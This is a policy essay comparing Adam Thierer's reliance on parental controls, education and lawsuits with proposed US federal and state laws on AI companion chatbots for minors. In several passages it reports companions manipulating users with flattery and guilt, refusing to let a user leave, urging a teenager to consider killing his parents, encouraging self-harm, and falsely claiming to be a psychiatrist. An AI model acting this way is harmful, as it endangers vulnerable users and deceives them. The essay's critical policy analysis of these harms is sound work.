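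Two other drafts would also displace state law. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes one by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a Senate draft that pairs preemption with a duty of care for AI companies. How these drafts would affect state laws on AI companions depends on their exemptions. If a three-year override passed soon with no exemption for child safety, it could suspend nine of the twelve state laws at about the time they were due to take effect.

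### One teenager under three sets of rules

Suppose a 15-year-old downloads an app whose chatbot plays a devoted friend. The table shows what each party would do under Thierer's approach, the amended GUARD Act, and a typical state law.

| | Thierer's approach | GUARD Act | Typical state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | Chooses its own age limit, safeguards and parental controls | Checks that each user is an adult and turns her away | Lets her in, discloses that the friend is AI, follows a crisis protocol, and adds protections if it has reason to know her age |
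| **Parent** | Sets household rules, talks with her and switches on controls | Cannot consent to her use | Can use the controls that the company must provide |
| **School** | Teaches AI literacy | Has no duty | Has no duty |
| **State** | Funds education and enforces existing law after harm | Can sue a company that lets her in | Enforces the companion law as well as existing law |

The outcomes differ most when something goes wrong, such as when a child claims to be 19. A false birth date would not satisfy the GUARD Act, although ITIF notes that young people can get around many age checks. Under most of the state laws, she would receive the adult version unless something revealed that she was a minor. Colorado goes further and requires companies to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate users' ages. Georgia has a similar but narrower requirement that depends on the risk that a feature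 will produce sexual content. Thierer's approach relies on a parent noticing the app or having already set the phone to block it.

If her parents did nothing, Thierer's approach would give her whatever protection the company chose to build, plus anything she remembered from school. The company's duties under a typical state law would still apply, because they don't depend on a parent. The GUARD Act would keep her out whatever her parents did, but it would also keep out a teenager whose parents had carefully reviewed and approved the app.

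If a girl tells the chatbot that she wants to hurt herself, the state law is clearest about what must happen, because it requires the company to detect the message and refer her to help. Under Thierer's approach, the response depends on the company's own policy, backed by the threat of a lawsuit. Under the GUARD Act, she is not supposed to be on the app. But she may have moved to a general chatbot, and the bill doesn't require companies to refer users in crisis to help. It punishes a company whose chatbot induces a minor to self-harm, which is a narrower protection.

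It is unclear which chatbots the GUARD Act would treat as companions. The bill's definition can include a chatbot that simulates emotional interaction and responds to a user's emotional disclosures. A general assistant that comforts a student after a bad exam might qualify, and a cautious company could respond by banning minors from the whole product or making the assistant less warm.

### Should the law require parental controls?

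The CHATBOT Act is harder for Thierer to oppose than the GUARD Act, because it mandates the tools he recommends. But if a parent never responds, the 15-year-old has open access under his approach, while under the CHATBOT Act she cannot open an account, provided the company knows her age.

The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, wants to go further. Its paper *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* argues that parents now have to choose between blocking AI completely and losing sight of what their child does with it. The institute believes device controls do not solve this because an app store may give an app the wrong age rating and a child may open an account that no parent has linked. It would require every minor to have a "custodial account" linked to a parent by default. Parents could choose between weekly summaries and immediate alerts, and set limits in ordinary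 language. Every quarter, companies would also have to publish the risks they had found, their safeguards and how well those safeguards worked. Of these proposals, this reporting requirement is the closest to Thierer's preference for disclosure over restriction.

ITIF takes a middle position. Its recommendation's heading says policymakers should "encourage" parental controls, but in the text below it Alex Ambrose favours requiring platforms to design controls that deal with manipulative rewards. ITIF also wants a law requiring device makers to offer an optional "child flag". A parent would set it once, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it. Adults would not have to prove their age, but the flag would protect only children whose parents switched it on.

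EFF objects that the CHATBOT Act would extend to 17-year-olds a consent rule that Congress wrote for children under 13, although no law makes a 17-year-old get permission to borrow a library book or use a search engine. It also warns that the conversation records could attract hackers or be used as evidence in a family dispute. The bill states that it does not require age verification, but EFF expects companies to verify ages anyway because they could be liable for a minor whose age they should have recognised. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* repeats EFF's objection to a design set by government.

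The objection to the records is the most persuasive. The bill would let a parent read everything, and its provisions on family accounts do not limit how long a company may keep the record. A teenager who wants to ask about sexuality, or about violence at home, may decide not to. The America First proposal has the same problem. It would alert parents to words such as "depression" and "sex", so if companies simply matched words, a student studying the Great Depression could trigger an alert. EFF's library comparison is weaker for companions because, unlike library books, they reply to users and encourage them to keep talking.

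These objections apply mainly to compulsory consent and monitoring. Companies could be required to offer time limits and let parents switch off rewards without producing transcripts of children's chats, and families would be free to ignore these tools. Legislators would still have to decide which choices to leave to parents. At the August hearing, Cruz argued that parents should be able to let a chatbot keep its memory of a child for longer, since this could help the child learn a language. Senator Maria Cantwell replied that unlimited memory was a risk to children.

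In 2008, Thierer objected to a duty to offer controls because most devices already had them. The same objection can be made today. The Cato Institute notes that ChatGPT lets parents link accounts, set time limits and restrict some content, and that Meta lets them disable one-to-one chats with AI characters. But very large companies make these products, and a 15-year-old can move to a smaller app that has no such controls. The America First proposal might not cover that app either, because it exempts developers below a threshold of monthly users.

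## What do advocates of child-safety laws object, and how strong are the replies?

### Many families never switch the controls on

Child-safety advocates first object that parental controls miss some children. The Age Verification Providers Association's *Low adoption rates make parental controls a poor substitute for age verification* cites surveys by Ofcom, the British media regulator. In 2023, only 13 percent of parents of children aged 3 to 17 used an app that monitors which apps the child opens and for how long. About a third used the controls built into a device. The association represents companies that sell age checks, so it gains if legislators lose faith in parental controls. Its figures also show wider use than the paper's title suggests, since seven in ten of the same parents had some technical control in place. A year earlier, 91 percent of parents knew about such tools and 70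 percent had used one, so some parents evidently know about them and choose not to use them.

Families that do use the controls get mixed results. Thirty studies looked at outcomes, all published between 2010 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Seventeen reported a benefit, such as less exposure to pornography, and twelve found no change. Six found that children lost useful opportunities online, and eight found harm, such as family conflict or lost trust. (Some studies reported more than one result.) The benefits were mostly small, and most of the research compared families at a single moment, so it cannot show that the controls caused them.

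The older research supports Thierer's view that education and household rules matter more than software. In a Latvian study that followed children for a year, parental controls predicted more compulsive internet use, while household rules and a good relationship with parents predicted less. But the same findings weaken his claim that parental controls are a good alternative to regulation.

There is little evidence on the newer chatbot controls. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, notes that outsiders know little about how well companies' safeguards work. Common Sense Media rates the chatbots of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Snap and Character.AI as "high risk" or "unacceptable" despite those safeguards. But these ratings cover the whole product and do not show what happens when a parent uses the controls.

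In *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts*, Mandy McLean, an AI developer and former teacher, describes opening two accounts on Character.AI, one with an adult's birth date and one with a 13-year-old's. The adult account recommended four chats, several of them sexual or abusive. The child's account blocked only one of the four. One of the three it left open was with a character that had refused to let her leave when she tried to end the conversation. The test shows that a company's age setting may do little, though it was one person's test in 2025, and Character.AI has since stopped offering open-ended chats to minors.

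The hardest case for Thierer's approach involves parents who did nearly everything he recommends. Sewell Setzer, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI in 2023, soon after he turned 14. His parents had delayed his use of the internet and warned him about predators and bullying. Apple's App Store rated the app for ages 12 and up, so restrictions on his device did not block it, and his mother thought it was a game. He became attached to a chatbot that played a romantic partner. His parents took him to a therapist, who suggested less screen time, but neither they nor the therapist knew about the relationship. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, and his parents found the conversations afterwards. The app's rating was raised to 17+ some months later.

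Another family, in Texas, sued over a 17-year-old autistic boy called J.F. in court papers. According to McLean's account of the complaint, an AI companion urged him to disobey his parents and to think about murdering them, and he then withdrew from other people and turned violent.

Thierer has long known that many parents do not use parental controls. In 2007 he called this "one of the great mysteries" of the debate (Collier, 2007, *Online parenting tools*). He offered an explanation in the Technology Liberation Front's *New PFF Study* (2009), where he pointed out that most American homes had no children. Many of the others had little need for controls because the children were very young or nearly grown, or because the parents relied on household rules. A low rate of use across all homes therefore proves little. He is right, but Ofcom's figures count only parents, so his argument is not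 enough to dismiss them.

Thierer (2013) gives a fuller answer in *The Pursuit of Privacy in a World Where Information Control Is Failing*, arguing that it matters whether the tools exist, not how many people use them. He was writing mainly about privacy tools such as ad blockers and mentioned parental controls as a parallel. The parallel fails because when a parent ignores a chatbot's settings, the child bears the risk.

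A defender of Thierer could reply that the law usually lets parents make risky choices for their children. That is a fair answer where a parent has understood and accepted the risk, but it does not help in Sewell's case, because his parents had chosen caution and a misleading age rating undermined that choice. JCOTS proposes that minors' accounts start with the most protective settings, which parents could then loosen. A parent's inattention would no longer leave a child with the weakest protection. Thierer opposed this kind of mandatory default in 2008.

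### Lessons do not change the product

Some advocates think the problem is how companies build chatbots. Public Citizen, a consumer group, is promoting a model state bill on emotionally manipulative AI, which it wrote with the Young People's Alliance. JCOTS lists the features that worry researchers. A chatbot may agree with whatever the user says, claim to have feelings, end each reply with a question to keep the conversation going, or make the user feel guilty for leaving. McLean explains that companies have a commercial motive, because they earn more when users stay longer and pay to remove limits. Character.AI has said that people who send a first message spend an average of over two hours on the service.

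The best evidence for this objection comes from research comparing different chatbots. In a 2025 study that JCOTS describes, researchers posed as teenagers in crisis and wrote to 25 popular chatbots, 15 companions and 10 general assistants. The general assistants responded appropriately more than 80 percent of the time, and the companions 22 percent of the time. The assistants referred the supposed teenager to a specific source of help in 73 percent of cases, and the companions in 11 percent. Teenagers' AI literacy cannot explain the gap, because the researchers played the teenager throughout. These products change often, so the results may become outdated, but the study shows that a company can build a chatbot that handles a crisis better.

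Another experiment assigned people from a representative sample of 3,000 to different kinds of chatbot. Those whose chatbot agreed with them uncritically later found dealing with other people more effortful and less satisfying. This is evidence of cause and effect, although the experiment measured dissatisfaction and not serious injury.

The research on severe harm is weaker. One team studied more than 390,000 messages from 19 users who said chatbots had done them serious psychological damage. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56 percent of cases, and in almost 10 percent they encouraged or assisted it. The researchers chose people who had already reported harm, so the figures don't measure how often a typical user gets such a reply. In a four-week trial with 981 adults, which McLean cites, heavier chatbot use was associated with greater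 loneliness, but lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more.

The evidence for education is also weak. An Australian school found that pupils saw much less pornography after it introduced a parental control app, but it had also added media literacy lessons and stricter discipline, so nobody can tell which of the three worked. For AI companions, the case for literacy rests more on plausibility than on measured changes in children's behavior. JCOTS cites a Common Sense Media survey in which about half of teenagers distrusted what chatbots told them, yet more than half used AI companions regularly. Teenagers can evidently doubt what a chatbot tells them and still want its company. Sewell's mother had taught him to avoid predators, but that did not prepare him for a chatbot that professed love.

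Gaia Bernstein, a law professor, draws the most far-reaching conclusion. In Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), she identifies three kinds of harm:

- Companions lack guardrails, so some encourage suicide, isolate teenagers from their families or exploit them sexually.
- Their makers use flattery and declarations of love to keep users attached.
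- Because a companion is always available and never judges, it may replace friendships and romances before a teenager has had any.

Bernstein compares this with medicine, where a new drug takes about nine years to reach the market and a new device about seven, because the maker must first show it is safe and effective. She thinks a public health approach would justify banning minors from using AI companions.

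The comparison explains why people might accept strict rules for a product that affects health, but it doesn't justify the ban. A company may sell a drug that passes its trials, including to children if the trials support that, whereas a flat ban gives a chatbot company no test to pass. If Bernstein wants approval before sale, she is asking for the full precautionary principle, with the drawbacks Thierer describes. A ban on companion chatbots would also miss most of the children she worries about. In the Pew survey JCOTS cites, 59 percent of teenagers used ChatGPT and only 9 percent used Character.AI.

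Thierer responds to such comparisons in a Technology Liberation Front post, arguing that governments find it far harder to impose age limits on speech than on physical products such as tobacco. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Transaction Costs of Protecting Children Under the First Amendment* (2023) adds that if the law puts the whole burden on social media companies, they may find it cheaper to exclude teenagers than to serve them safely. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chats for minors suggests the prediction was sound. It is less clear whether teenagers lost much. Nearly 40 percent of the companion users in the Common Sense survey said they had applied social skills from the chatbot in real life, but that is their own estimate.

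These replies are stronger against bans than against rules for particular features. The advocates have the better argument on features such as chatbot messages begging a child not to log off, because a lesson may help the child resist, but the company can remove the messages for every child at once.

### Companies may not protect children unless someone makes them

Thierer counts on companies to adopt good practices under pressure from customers and the press. His critics point to Meta. In August 2025, reports that its chatbots had held romantic conversations with minors led lawmakers to investigate, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Meta said it had removed the policies in question and that they were inconsistent with its current standards. Its answer concerned written policies rather than a malfunction, and parents had no way to read those policies when deciding whether to let a child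 use the product.

Critics also accuse the industry of weakening the laws meant to restrain it. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared chatbot bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six resembled an Oregon law, but with changes that favoured companies. Five exempted chatbots that operate inside another service, which could have spared Meta and Google. The bills also restricted lawsuits by injured users and narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a minor. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said he had seen no model bill and that Google had been consistent about what it wanted. He also warned that a stricter duty to identify minors could force companies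 to collect more data about everyone. The similarities suggest coordination but do not prove that Google wrote the bills.

Companies have nevertheless added safeguards that no federal law required. Besides the parental controls on ChatGPT and on Meta's AI characters, JCOTS lists these:

- OpenAI estimates which ChatGPT users are under 18 and gives them a restricted version.
- Google lets parents switch its chatbot off for children under 13 and blocks it from acting as a companion to minors.
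- Snap lets parents disable its chatbot.

The order of events makes this less impressive. Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors in 2025, after families sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls that September, about a month after the parents of a 16-year-old sued over his death. Meta announced its settings after the August reports and the investigation. Snap is the best example for Thierer, since it added its control in 2024, before most of the lawsuits and investigations. Timing alone does not prove that legal pressure caused the other changes, but Thierer acknowledged a similar pattern with mobile phone bills, where companies acted after a regulator hinted at rules.

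JCOTS concludes from the history of social media that voluntary commitments have largely failed to prevent harm. The evidence on chatbots so far doesn't support such a harsh conclusion, since some of the new safeguards are substantial. But if companies improve mainly when they expect a lawsuit or a statute, voluntary measures depend partly on a credible legal threat, and companies might not behave the same way if a policy removed it.

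Thierer's supporters can use the Google story to argue against legislation. If large companies can shape six state bills, legislation does not reliably protect against commercial interests either, and a weak law may do harm by persuading parents that the problem is solved. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, who wants stronger rules, similarly feared that legislators would feel "they did their job" while children remained unprotected. These risks are a good reason to read each bill closely, but they do not favour voluntary practice over a well-drafted law, because the same companies control the voluntary practice entirely.

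### A lawsuit comes after the injury

Thierer relies on existing law to deal with harm that education and tools fail to prevent. He made this case about privacy policy in his Senate testimony, *A Status Update on the Development of Voluntary Do-Not-Track Standards* (2013), where he said that the FTC, state courts and class actions could all respond when someone documents a serious harm. Advocates of child-safety laws answer that no remedy is adequate when a child has died.

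Families have now sued several companies. Sewell's mother sued Character.AI in 2024, and two Texas families followed. The company has since agreed to settle with the families, so no jury will decide in their cases whether its product was defective. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in 2025. They allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death and presented itself as his "only confidant", according to *OpenAI's Mass Shooter Problem, Colorado Passes Big Tech's Chatbot Bill*, a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. OpenAI denies responsibility. In early 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass killing and later to take his own life. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that rulings in such cases could in practice set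 safety standards.

States have also sued AI companies. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Florida alleges, among other claims, that a gunman sought advice from ChatGPT before he killed two people at Florida State University. It also accuses OpenAI of deceptive trade practices, JCOTS reports, for promoting ChatGPT in a way that leads ordinary consumers to believe it has clinical expertise. Kentucky had already sued Character.AI that January, alleging that its design gets minors addicted.

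This activity supports Thierer in one respect, because officials did not need a new AI statute to bring Florida's deceptive-practices claim. Existing law can also work before anyone is hurt. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI because one of its chatbots had presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry", a false claim that was enough for the board to act. Officials can apply pressure without suing, too. In September 2025, the FTC ordered several companies to explain how they test companions for safety, and state attorneys general wrote to Apple, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others demanding stronger protection for children.

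The weak point of relying on lawsuits is still that they are slow. Social media companies operated for many years before juries held them liable. JCOTS reports a recent $375 million verdict in New Mexico against Meta for misleading the public about safety, and a California verdict that held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design. A child who was 13 when these products spread is now an adult. Large judgments may deter the next company, but they are much less of a deterrent to small developers with few assets, who may have the weakest safeguards.

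After-the-fact remedies also work only if someone can bring a case. Only the attorney general could have enforced several of the bills that Transformer examined, and Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, warned that some attorneys general lack the staff to enforce such laws. Anyone who prefers enforcement to regulation therefore has reason to want well-funded attorneys general and to oppose limits on private lawsuits. Thierer's dislike of trial lawyers is hard to reconcile with that position.

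### Does the evidence meet Thierer's own test?

Thierer would consider a rule only after evidence of clear harm or market failure, and he has grounds to say that the advocates have not shown clear harm. JCOTS accepts that there is little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, and it calls the research on minors limited. In his article on technopanics, Thierer objected to a similar argument about violent films and games. He said that other influences, such as a child's upbringing and mental state, might explain the behaviour, that children react differently to the same material, and that an upsetting event can lead people to blame whatever medium the child had used. Each objection also applies to the advocates' argument. For example, Sewell's therapist diagnosed anxiety, although his family says that his decline began after he started using the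 app.

The other answer is that his test requires clear harm but does not specify that the harm must appear in population statistics. JCOTS cites researchers who told the British government that documented harm to individuals has been enough to get other unsafe products regulated. Chatbots also leave better evidence than films did. Nobody can observe what a particular child makes of a film, but a chat log records what the product said to the child, when it said it, and how the child replied. The log cannot prove what caused a death, but it can show that a chatbot encouraged a child who had just disclosed suicidal thoughts. That is a clear failure of the product, and a court or legislator need not wait for a national study to treat it as one.

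The case for market failure is stronger. Thierer wrote in 2013 that officials would struggle to claim a market failure when so many privacy tools were available, but buyers can have many tools and still be unable to judge a product. Parents cannot see how an AI companion will respond to a child in crisis, and the 12+ rating gave Sewell's parents false information. Economists consider this kind of gap between what sellers and buyers know a standard form of market failure. JCOTS recommends that companies file risk assessments and report serious incidents to state agencies. Because Thierer prefers disclosure to restriction, he would find that requirement much harder to reject than a ban.
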